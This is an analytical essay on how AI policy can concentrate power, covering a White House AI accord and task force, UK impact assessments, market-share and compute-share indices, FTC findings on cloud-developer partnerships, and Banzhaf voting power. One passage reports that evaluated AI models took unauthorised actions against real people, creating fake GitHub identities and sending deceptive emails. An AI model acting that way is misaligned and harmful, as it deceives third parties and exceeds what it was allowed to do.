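Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI) on September 29. They promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with the companies. It reports to him and his chief of staff. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, signing the accord was voluntary, and nothing released at the time gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

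Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other leaders are Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. There are sensible reasons for such a body. A company whose model has just broken into someone's network should know whom to call, and separate agencies may each assume that another is handling the problem.

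But it also brings together officials whose separation used to protect companies a little. Michael is to build the system through which AI companies report breaches and other failures (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic will report its worst mistakes through a system designed by an official who publicly calls the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Even if he handles the reports fairly, a company in that position has to consider its contract disputes when it decides how much to disclose, which could make the reports less useful for safety.

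The task force has acquired little formal control so far. It adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. At the meeting, it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and it discussed no new laws or rules.

The force's actual control may be larger. Its leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", though it has no stated power to punish anyone. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the signatories agreed on deadlines on December 3. Each company is to have an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by January 31, 2027 to review its compliance.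 Companies are thus organizing parts of their internal governance around a timetable agreed with the White House. How much of this is due to the force depends on what the companies would have done anyway (Dahl's p₂), and several of them had asked for more oversight themselves.

The Justice Department has since set up a unit to work with Clayton, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* describes. A coordinating office can grow this way without anyone deciding that it should, because other agencies go through it for convenience and may later find it awkward to bypass.

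A single national AI project would concentrate power much further, because it would put the models under one authority. Forethought, a research organisation, warns in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that a government would probably design such a project during a crisis and use whatever plan was already available. Officials working in a hurry are unlikely to spend much time deciding who could later remove the project's director.

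### Restriction may also prevent a catastrophe

The hardest objection to this argument is that some of these policies might save many lives. If a model could help a small group cause a pandemic or shut down a power grid, restricting it to approved users may be right even though it concentrates power, since a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

Recent tests make the concern about cyberattacks more concrete. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during evaluations, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. The tests show what publicly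 available systems might attempt without safeguards, but not that criminals could cause a catastrophe with these models. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still support restrictions if they consider the risk high enough to justify them.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for making AI widely available. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and think that attempts to restrict it to a few organisations would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a flaw in one of them affects everybody at once. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a mail provider can check the message and its links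 for signs of fraud. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

This argument seems persuasive for many cyberattacks, because a company can often fix a flaw within days. It is less persuasive for biology, because billions of people can't be protected that quickly. The disagreement also depends on how fast AI improves. There will be time to build defences if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, but there may not be if a model can go from harmless to very dangerous in a few months.

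The trade-off can be written as a simple comparison. Let Δm be the amount by which a restriction lowers the probability of catastrophic misuse, and Hm the harm that misuse would do. Let Δc be the amount by which it raises the probability of entrenched power, and Hc the harm of that. Leaving aside its other costs and benefits, the restriction is worth having if

Δm × Hm > Δc × Hc

Nobody has good estimates of any of these four quantities, but the inequality still gives a reason to look for changes to a policy that make Δc much smaller and leave Δm nearly as large.

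An expiry date is probably the most promising of these changes. A restriction on a closed model prevents less misuse as other developers catch up, and Chinese companies already publish open models close to the American frontier. But the office that runs the restriction does not lose power in the same way, because staff, budgets and lists of approved users tend to last longer than the reasons for them. If a restriction lapses unless officials renew it with fresh evidence, most of the protection remains and the office is less likely to become permanent.

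Publishing the criteria for approved users should also reduce safety very little. The government may have good reason to keep secret the test that shows a model is dangerous, but that doesn't justify hiding how a hospital can apply for access or appeal. Including a few institutions that might oppose the government, such as courts and legislative committees, would help too, although every extra user is another possible source of leaks.

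For a national project, Forethought proposes governing boards with several kinds of members, external audits, expiry clauses, oversight that works with classified material, and guarantees of access so that no single company controls everything. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question its work. None of these designs removes the trade-off, because a board with several members may be too slow in an emergency, and Forethought acknowledges that some of its proposed rules for government AI could delay adoption while rivals press ahead.

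### What happens without a policy

Power also shifts when governments do nothing, so none of this is a general argument against AI policies. If no law restricts a dangerous capability, its developer decides who may use it first and on what terms. If no one slows down, the leading developers may pull further ahead. By Stead and Hobbs's count, three companies already control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

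The Anthropic dispute is partly a result of inaction. According to Forethought, the only US rule on autonomous weapons is a departmental directive, which the department could withdraw at any time, and no specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI. Congress could have decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It had not, so the answer depended on a contract clause, and the decision fell to two people, a defence secretary and a chief executive, who argued over the clause for a few days in February.

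An assessor should therefore compare a policy with what would probably happen without it, rather than with the present distribution of power, which will change either way. If the benefits agency never adopts an AI policy, its caseworkers may well start pasting claims into a chatbot on their own. The chatbot's supplier would then gain influence over who receives benefits, with no government contract to limit that influence.

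## What do governments' existing impact assessments examine?

In an impact assessment, officials compare the likely effects of a proposed measure with those of its alternatives, usually including doing nothing. Governments write many of these, so anyone who proposes a power-concentration assessment should expect to be told that somebody already does this work. Six of the main kinds are below.

| Assessment | Trigger | Question to answer | Author | Does it cover control over institutions? |
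|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulatory analysis (Executive Order 12866) | A federal agency's rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, among other grounds | Do the benefits justify the costs, compared with alternatives? | The agency, with White House review | No, though it covers competition |
| US Office of Management and Budget memoranda on AI use and procurement (April 2025) | An agency uses "high-impact" AI or buys AI, outside national security systems | Do the benefits justify the risks, and could the agency change supplier? | The agency | Partly: dependence on a supplier |
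| EU Better Regulation assessment (2021 guidelines) | A European Commission proposal with significant economic, social or environmental effects | Which option solves the problem best, and at what cost? | The Commission, with review by its Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Not as a separate question |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27, EU AI Act) | First use of certain high-risk AI systems by public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Whom could the system harm, and who will oversee it? | The organisation using the system | Partly: human oversight |
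| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision | How seriously could the decisions affect people and the environment? | The department | No |
| OECD Competition Assessment Toolkit | A government chooses to use it | Would the measure limit suppliers, their rivalry or their customers' choices? | Usually officials or a competition authority | Only control gained through markets |

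All of these duties already apply except Article 27, which the EU has postponed to December 2, 2027. The American threshold returned to $100 million in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an amendment that had doubled it. His budget office gave agencies until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI. Canada's directive took effect in 2019, and the government revised it in June 2025. The OECD toolkit is voluntary.

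The American procurement memorandum comes closest to a power analysis. It tells agencies to avoid being locked in to one supplier, for instance by securing the right to move their data elsewhere. An official following it to buy the benefits agency's system would have to consider the supplier's leverage, but not what the minister gains once he no longer needs the caseworkers.

None of the federal measures that probably shifted the most control over AI in 2026 required a regulatory analysis, the main American form of policy assessment. These analyses cover rules that federal agencies issue, so Trump's June order on AI, the White House accord and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force did not need one. Neither did the exclusion of Anthropic, because it was a decision about a single supplier, and most rules on military functions are exempt anyway.

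### The UK's assessment of 2023

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on how Britain should govern AI. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.) The accompanying analysis, DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), is a useful historical case because it compares four quite different ways of distributing authority over AI:

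- Option 0 was to do nothing, on the assumption that the EU would adopt its AI Act as drafted in 2021.
- Option 1 was to give existing regulators a set of principles that they could follow voluntarily.
- Option 2, which the government preferred, was to place regulators under a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, with new central functions to monitor and support them.
- Option 3 was to create a single AI regulator that would enforce new legal requirements modelled on the EU's.

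DSIT compared the options mostly by cost. It put the net cost over ten years, relative to doing nothing, at £168 million for option 1, £351 million for option 2 and £7.5 billion for option 3. It counted the time businesses would spend reading the rules, the cost of complying with them, profits lost when regulators prohibited a system or a firm closed, and the cost of the regulators. The only benefit it expressed in money was extra demand for AI products if the public trusted them more, worth between £36 million and £57 million. It described other benefits, including fewer harms to consumers, without putting a monetary value on them.

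The gap between options 2 and 3 depends heavily on guesses. The estimated cost of compliance to business is 33 times as high under option 3, largely because DSIT assumed that a firm's costs under option 2 would be 10% of those under the EU's rules. DSIT rated this figure red in its own log of assumptions, commenting "No evidence to support this estimate". Even a large error would not change the ranking, however. If the true figure were 50%, compliance under option 2 would cost about £1 billion, still far below the £6.7 billion for option 3. DSIT also acknowledged that it could not estimate the effects accurately at that stage.

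### What it said about competition

DSIT checked whether its preferred option, option 2, would create competition problems, though it did not treat such problems as a reason to regulate. Following guidance from the UK's competition authority, officials considered whether the option would limit the number of suppliers, their ability or incentive to compete, or consumers' choices and information. These are essentially the OECD toolkit's questions. Officials concluded that the effect would be neutral or slightly positive, mainly because a small firm would face costs of only about £990.

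That seems reasonable for option 2, but the test did not cover option 3, where it would have been more informative. DSIT's cost model for option 3 used £37,000 per high-risk system, whatever the size of the firm. On its assumptions about how many systems firms have, if all the systems were high-risk, a large developer with ten would pay five times as much as a small one with two, though its revenue might be hundreds of times larger. The officials had the numbers to examine how safety rules can favour big companies, and they noted that stakeholders expected heavier proposals to affect competition most. But they had already rejected option 3 on cost, so they had no need to go further.

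The test also treated the AI sector as one global market, in which a firm selling a scheduling tool and a developer of frontier models were both just suppliers. Even perfect answers to the four questions would therefore have shown little about who controls the most capable systems.

### Who would have gained control?

DSIT came closest to considering the concentration of power when it discussed other countries. It wanted Britain to be "a rule maker rather than a rule taker" and worried that companies everywhere would adopt EU requirements. This concern was only about power between states.

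The British assessment deals briefly with formal powers. DSIT noted that option 2 would create no new law-making powers, and that regulators who wanted more authority would have to make a separate case for it. Under option 3, the new regulator could fine a company up to 6% of its global revenue, a power the assessment lists under enforcement costs. The table of key risks includes wrong cost estimates, changes to EU law and missing funding, but has no entry for who would direct the new bodies or who could stop them.

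An assessor could have gone much further using DSIT's own descriptions of the options. Under options 0 and 1, most decisions would stay with developers and with the regulators who chose to act, and DSIT had found that some regulators lacked the skills or staff to act. Option 3 would transfer the most formal control, to a regulator of about 300 people, but it would do so publicly, because Parliament would have to pass a law setting out the regulator's powers.

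Option 2 is the hardest to judge. DSIT estimated that 61 existing regulators had AI risks within their remit. The government would write the principles that all of them had to consider and could update those principles "flexibly", while a central staff of about 50 would monitor the framework. A minister who rewrote the fairness principle might therefore change what dozens of regulators investigated, without asking Parliament for new powers. In the terms used earlier, formal control would hardly change, but some actual control might shift to central government. DSIT estimated that the central staff would cost £5.8 million a year and described their tasks in detail, but when comparing the options it did not consider how much influence these staff would give a minister over independent regulators.

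The effect might have been small, because a regulator with a duty to have regard to a principle can still consider it and decide against it. Some coordination among 61 regulators was also clearly useful. A power analysis might well have supported option 2, with the sole recommendation that Parliament approve changes to the principles, which would have added very little burden.

### What the UK has done since

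*Publication of UK Government's Response to its 2023 White Paper on AI* (Brown, 2024) reports that the government's consultation response, in February 2024, kept to a regulatory rather than a legislative approach. On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI. The report lists ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to inspect models or halt their deployment. The committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. None of the report's ten headings concerns the power that the government would gain by filling the gaps.

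Meanwhile, ministers have been pursuing some powers over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. On October 19, 2026, the government proposed an amendment to the bill on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen, and secondary legislation and consultation are to follow.

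Commentators disagree about how much the new clause covers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Neither is neutral, since Miller's company uses AI agents and he wants stricter rules, while Smith worries about delays in getting American models. When an MP asked the minister in November for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. If the minister himself had no example ready, it would be unwise to rely on either reading.

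### What constitutional review catches

British governments have to explain new powers for ministers. UK Parliament notes that the government supplies a delegated powers memorandum for every public bill, justifying any power to make law that the bill delegates, usually to ministers. DSIT's memorandum on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* explains why the government wants each power and which parliamentary procedure would apply. Two House of Lords committees then examine such powers. This process is probably the nearest thing Britain has to a power analysis, and a new assessment that ignored it would waste effort.

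It has at least two limits, which this bill illustrates. One is that a clause can be written after the committees have reported. The Constitution Committee's *3rd Report* (2026) on the bill came out on July 1 and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *7th Report* (2026) on July 21, about three months before the AI clause existed. Smith complained that peers would have a single day to consider the clause.

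The other is secrecy, because the bill lets ministers issue directions that they may want to withhold for reasons of national security. In February 2026 an MP asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise even the redacted ones, and the minister answered "Yes". He was more guarded in a letter nine days later, promising to lay directions before Parliament by default but saying that where security prevented this, other forms of scrutiny "could be used" (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). That MPs noticed this weakness in a check on ministers counts in favour of constitutional review, though they did not obtain a firm promise to fix it.

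### Power that the government itself gains

Even if done well, the existing reviews would also miss the main problem at the benefits agency, which is that the minister could increase refusals overnight once software replaces the caseworkers. If three suppliers bid for the contract, a competition authority would have little reason to object, and competition law mostly covers firms rather than ministers who gain control of their own agencies. A rights assessment would look for claimants whom the system might wrongly refuse. It would also record who oversees the system, but an oversight team that answers to the minister could satisfy that requirement. Constitutional reviewers might never see the change, because a minister who already runs the agency needs no new law to replace its caseworkers with software.

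Governments can reply that increasing state power is sometimes the whole purpose of a policy. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, pointed out in October 2026 that the country depends on technology developed elsewhere. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes him as arguing that if the state cannot control it, "neither can the people that it represents". This is a good argument for letting a government take power from foreign companies. But voters benefit only as long as they and their representatives can check what ministers do with that power, so an assessor would need to examine whether they can.

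### The joint effect of several policies

Officials nearly always assess one measure at a time, which can hide the combined effect of several. For example, the government proposed 64 amendments to the cyber bill, which would also set up a regime for high-risk vendors and let ministers create a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing, according to a peer quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). If all this goes ahead, the same small group of ministers could buy from an AI company, clear its contracts and investigate its accidents. A memorandum that justifies each power separately would not show this overlap, and the cabinet committee does not require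 a memorandum because it can be set up without a bill.

Adding up the separate assessments can also understate the total effect. Suppose an unlawful instruction to the benefits agency's system has to get past an engineer, who may refuse to carry it out, and an outside auditor, who reads the logs and can have it blocked. If each stops it half the time, independently of the other, it gets through with probability

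0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

A staffing policy that removes the engineer raises the probability that neither check stops the order from 0.25 to 0.5. A security policy that hides the logs from the auditor has the same effect if the engineer is still there. Two analysts assessing the policies separately would each report an increase of 0.25, or 0.5 in total, but the two policies together raise the probability to 1, an increase of 0.75. The numbers are invented, but separate assessments understate the combined effect in this way whenever either of two checks could have stopped an order alone, because each policy looks tolerable as long as the other check remains.

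### Does this require a new assessment?

For many policies, adding a question to an existing assessment would probably be enough. DSIT's 2023 document already had sections on small firms, competition, innovation, the environment, equality and trade. Officials could have added a page on who could direct the central functions and who could stop them, using facts they had already collected. A separate regime would cost more, and busy officials might respond to it with a standard paragraph.

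Adding the question to existing assessments would not help with executive orders, voluntary accords, procurement decisions or new committees of ministers, because these often don't require an assessment. The case for a new kind of assessment is strongest for these measures. It is also fairly strong for the combined effects of several policies, because an official responsible for one bill has neither the time nor much reason to study what other departments are doing to the same agency.

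## What do market shares and compute shares show?

An official who adds a question about power to an existing assessment will probably look for numbers first, and market shares are the easiest to find. Competition authorities have relied on them for decades, and researchers now publish estimates of who sells AI chips, who owns them and who uses them. These numbers measure control over resources, which is only part of power. They can also vary widely for the same industry, depending on what the analyst counts as a single actor.

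### How the index works

The standard summary of market shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market with four firms, whose shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% produce an HHI of 2,600. A market with a single firm has the maximum HHI of 10,000, and one with many tiny firms has an HHI close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, which may be easier to picture. An HHI of 2,600 is equivalent to slightly fewer than four equal firms.

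American authorities call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with a share above 30%. The companies can try to rebut this presumption. The thresholds are partly a matter of convention. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that under the 2010 guidelines the presumption began at 2,500 points and an increase of 200, so a market at 2,000 became "highly concentrated" in 2023 only because the threshold changed.

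When two firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab. The same formula can describe a policy's effect. If a licensing rule forces a firm with 5% of the market to close, and a firm with 20% picks up all its customers, the HHI rises by 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points, as it would if the larger firm had bought the smaller one. No merger authority would review the change, because there was no acquisition, but an assessor could at least report the increase.

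### Chips and the factories that make them

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the market for AI chips, by value sold, in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone puts the HHI between 6,889 and 7,178, however Nvidia's rivals divide the rest. Nvidia contributes 83² = 6,889 points. Its rivals add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and 17² = 289 points if a single firm holds the remaining 17%. An HHI in this range is equivalent to a market with fewer than 1.5 equal-sized firms.

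The figure depends on what counts as a sale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, and *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, notes that customers can't buy these chips and can only rent them through the companies' cloud services. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Google's own chips had the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025, or about a fifth of the world total. This doesn't contradict the 83%, because Epoch's estimate covers computing power built up over several years, while the 83% is a share of one quarter's sales by value. The conclusion is also fairly safe, since the HHI would still be at least 4,900 if Nvidia's share were 70%.

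Chip manufacturing appears to be even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%, which implies an HHI between 8,100 and 8,200. Large chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD outsource their manufacturing to companies like TSMC. If a new designer that also used TSMC took half of Nvidia's sales, the HHI for chips would roughly halve, but both firms would depend on the same factories. An assessor who looked only at chip sales would conclude that control had spread out, and would miss that TSMC could halt production for both firms.

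### Who has the compute?

The three companies that Stead and Hobbs credit with over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, or compute, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their joint share sounds as alarming as the chip figure but says much less about the HHI. If the three firms have equal shares and everyone else is tiny, the index is

3 × 22.2² ≈ 1,480

which is only moderately concentrated. If one of the three has nearly all of their joint share and a single outsider has the remaining third, the index is above 5,500. The headline figure is compatible with either.

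The figure also seems to be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta had roughly 10%, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have owned at most about 61%. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share at "about two-thirds", which may have been mistakenly attributed to only three of them.

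Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 25% of the total, and lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners, which limits the share any other owner could have. This narrows the HHI to between about 1,160 and 1,700, depending on how the remaining compute was divided. By the American standard, ownership of AI compute was moderately concentrated at the end of 2025.

Shares calculated from the same chips vary widely with how the market is defined. If all the companies from one country count as a single actor, the five American firms have a combined 71% and Chinese companies have about 5%. If compute is counted by user rather than by owner, the shares are much smaller, because cloud companies rent out a lot of what they own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025,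 and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. The ranges below are calculated from Epoch's estimates.

| Who counts as one actor | Approximate shares at the end of 2025 | HHI | American category |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners from one country | Five US companies 71%, Chinese companies 5%, unknown 24% | 5,070 to 9,050 | Highly concentrated |
| Each owner | Google 25%, Meta 10%, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle 36% together, others 29% | 1,160 to 1,700 | Moderately concentrated |
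| Each user | Google DeepMind 12%, OpenAI 11%, Anthropic 6%, Meta's AI lab 5%, xAI 4%, others 62% | 340 to 950 | Below the moderate band |

The last row assumes that no other user had more than 10%, which is a guess. Epoch calls its estimates of use tentative and doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models. All three rows measure chips by their peak speed on paper, which may differ from their performance in practice. Other datasets have larger gaps. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covers 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity, so the dataset would be a poor basis for calculating anyone's share of the world total.

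Which definition to use depends on the policy. For an export control, the shares by country matter most, although they assume that a government can direct what its companies do with their chips. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that doing so is not always easy. The 5% figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That would be only about 0.5% of the world total, so rented compute is probably the more important omission.

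An assessor should look at who owns compute if the concern is that someone could cut developers off, and at who uses it if the concern is that one company could run a vast AI workforce. Shares of ownership can stay the same while use changes a lot. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, for up to $15 billion a year (a price that also covers part of Colossus 2). xAI still owns the chips, so the HHI for owners doesn't change, even though a good deal of computing power has moved from xAI to one of its rivals.

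Shares of use may also change quickly. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their joint share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch presents this as a naive extrapolation and argues that limits on chip production would eventually constrain such growth. Still, an assessor who finds a low HHI for users in 2025 has little reason to assume it will stay low for the life of a policy.

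### Why revenue shares are harder to use

The available revenue figures are a weak basis for calculating an HHI of frontier models, though revenue would be a natural measure to use. Epoch reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. A market share calculated in January would have been badly out of date by April. Epoch's data for OpenAI is older. Annualised revenue is also a projection from a short period, so it differs from what a company earned over the past year.

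Revenue shares also give almost no weight to open-weight models, because the developer may earn nothing from them. Epoch thinks demand for these models may be surging. If a government department switched from a smaller supplier's paid model to a free one, it might become less dependent on that supplier, but a revenue-based HHI could rise because the supplier would lose revenue.

### When one company owns part of another

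The HHI treats every firm as independent. But if a cloud company owns part of an AI developer and both sell AI models, the cloud company has some reason to compete less hard, since it shares in the developer's profits. Economists account for this with a modified HHI, which adds points for financial ties between rivals.

Suppose firm A has a market share of a, firm B has a share of b, and A owns a fraction β of B. If A has no say in B's decisions, its stake adds

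β × a × b

to the ordinary HHI. If A controls B completely despite owning only that fraction, the stake adds

(β + 1/β) × a × b

If A and B each have 20% of the market and A owns a quarter of B, the stake adds 100 points if A does not control B and 1,700 points if it does. A full merger, where β is 1, would add 800, which matches the 2ab of the merger guidelines. Control with a small stake adds more than a merger because A would bear only a quarter of B's losses, so it could gain by running B badly and taking over its customers.

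A stake that brings control can thus add 17 times as many points as one of the same size that doesn't. An analyst can often learn a stake's size from press reports, but the degree of control tends to depend on contracts that outsiders never see.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, according to public reports, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon and Google reportedly held shares in Anthropic without votes, which on paper looks like the case without control. The FTC staff found several other ways in which a cloud company might influence a developer:

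- At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
- Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024. One person had also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.
- At least one contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud. Nor could the developer attract customers by selling them a substantially better model directly.
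- Developers promised to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Anthropic's reported commitments were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google.

Some of these terms resemble a veto over particular decisions more than control over the company. The staff noted that partners had used their rights to varying degrees, and that some rights could affect a developer's daily operations more than others. The published report also omits many names and details to protect trade secrets, so a reader often can't tell which company held which right. It therefore remains unclear whether a given stake is closer to the 100-point case or the 1,700-point case, even though a government agency has read the contracts.

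The modified HHI covers only firms that compete in the same market, so it would miss much of what the staff described, such as a developer's dependence on its cloud supplier. The FTC's summary of the study quotes a cloud company employee who complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. A small developer that can't get chips for this reason is at a disadvantage, but neither index would change until the developer also lost customers.

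Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, voted to publish the report but dissented from the section on what the partnerships might lead to. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. This is a fair objection to the forecasts, but it does not apply to the account of the contract terms, and Ferguson thought the company documents had added valuable insights.

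The evidence is also dated, because the companies supplied documents only up to September 2024, when Microsoft was publicly described as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Google (in 2025) and Amazon (in February 2026). Having more suppliers probably makes it easier for OpenAI to refuse any one of them, but it could also leave OpenAI with obligations to several companies.

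American merger rules were not designed for ties like these. The FTC staff describe deals from 2024 in which a large company hired a start-up's experts and licensed its technology without buying the start-up. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports that the authorities have shown interest in new rules for such deals, which companies may structure to avoid reporting a merger. The authorities also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026).

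### Low shares with weak checks, and high shares with strong ones

Even perfect ownership data would leave out most of what happened at the benefits agency. Competition between suppliers does not restore the caseworkers' ability to refuse. With ten equally large suppliers, the HHI is only 1,000, but if one objects to the minister's instruction, nine others would gladly take the contract. A sole supplier's refusal might stop her. Breaking up this monopoly would lower the HHI but could also remove a check on the minister.

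A high HHI can also exaggerate a company's power. The operator of a local electricity network often has no competitors, which gives an HHI of 10,000, but a regulator may set its charges and require it to connect customers it would rather turn away. A dominant AI company under similarly strict rules could have less control over its customers than a smaller, unregulated company. That would depend on whether the regulator understood the company well enough to overrule it, and on whether ministers or the company could replace a regulator who tried. Market shares don't show either, so an assessor has to study how the institutions work.

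## How could control over an institution be measured?

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf used the board that governed Nassau County, on Long Island, to show that a member's share of the votes can differ from their share of control. The board had six supervisors, with 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. In the usual textbook version of his example, a measure needs 16 of the 30 votes to pass. Any two of the three largest supervisors can pass a measure together, because even 9 and 7 make 16. A measure that only one of them supports gets at most 14 votes and fails, even if all three smaller supervisors vote for it. The three smaller supervisors therefore hold a sixth of the votes but can never change an outcome.

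### Counting decisive votes

The index now named after Banzhaf puts a number on this. An analyst lists every combination of yes votes that passes a measure, then counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the measure would fail if that member alone switched to no. If ηᵢ is the count for member i, the index is

βᵢ = ηᵢ ÷ (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

In the textbook example, 32 combinations of members can pass a measure, and they contain 48 critical votes. Each of the three largest members casts 16 of these, so each has a third of the power, and the other three members have none.

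But the majority of 16 is probably wrong. In *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals noted that the county's charter barred any town from casting more than half of the board's total vote, so the two supervisors from Hempstead, the largest town, could not form a majority. In the textbook version, they hold 18 of the 30 votes and could pass anything on their own. Most likely, Hempstead's population entitled it to 24 of 36 votes, the charter cut the 24 to 18, and the board still required 19 votes, a majority of the original 36. A later figure fits this explanation. By 1964 Hempstead held 62 of the six supervisors' 115 votes, or 54%, but the court put its share at 49.6%, which is 62 out of 125.

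Changing the majority from 16 to 19 changes the index a great deal, although every supervisor keeps the same number of votes:

| Supervisor | Votes | Share of votes | Index if 16 votes pass a measure | Index if 19 votes pass a measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (each of two) | 9 | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| North Hempstead | 7 | 23% | 33% | 18% |
| Oyster Bay | 3 | 10% | 0% | 18% |
| Glen Cove | 1 | 3% | 0% | 2% |
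| Long Beach | 1 | 3% | 0% | 2% |

Oyster Bay goes from no power to as much as North Hempstead, which has more than twice its votes. Banzhaf's general point holds under either rule, but an assessor who got the rule wrong would have wrongly told three supervisors that they were powerless. Luxembourg is a safer example of a powerless member. From 1958 to 1972 it had one vote when the European Community's ministers decided by qualified majority. A proposal needed 12 votes, and the other five countries had 2 or 4 each, so their votes for a proposal always added up to an even number and Luxembourg's one vote could never raise the total from below 12 to 12.

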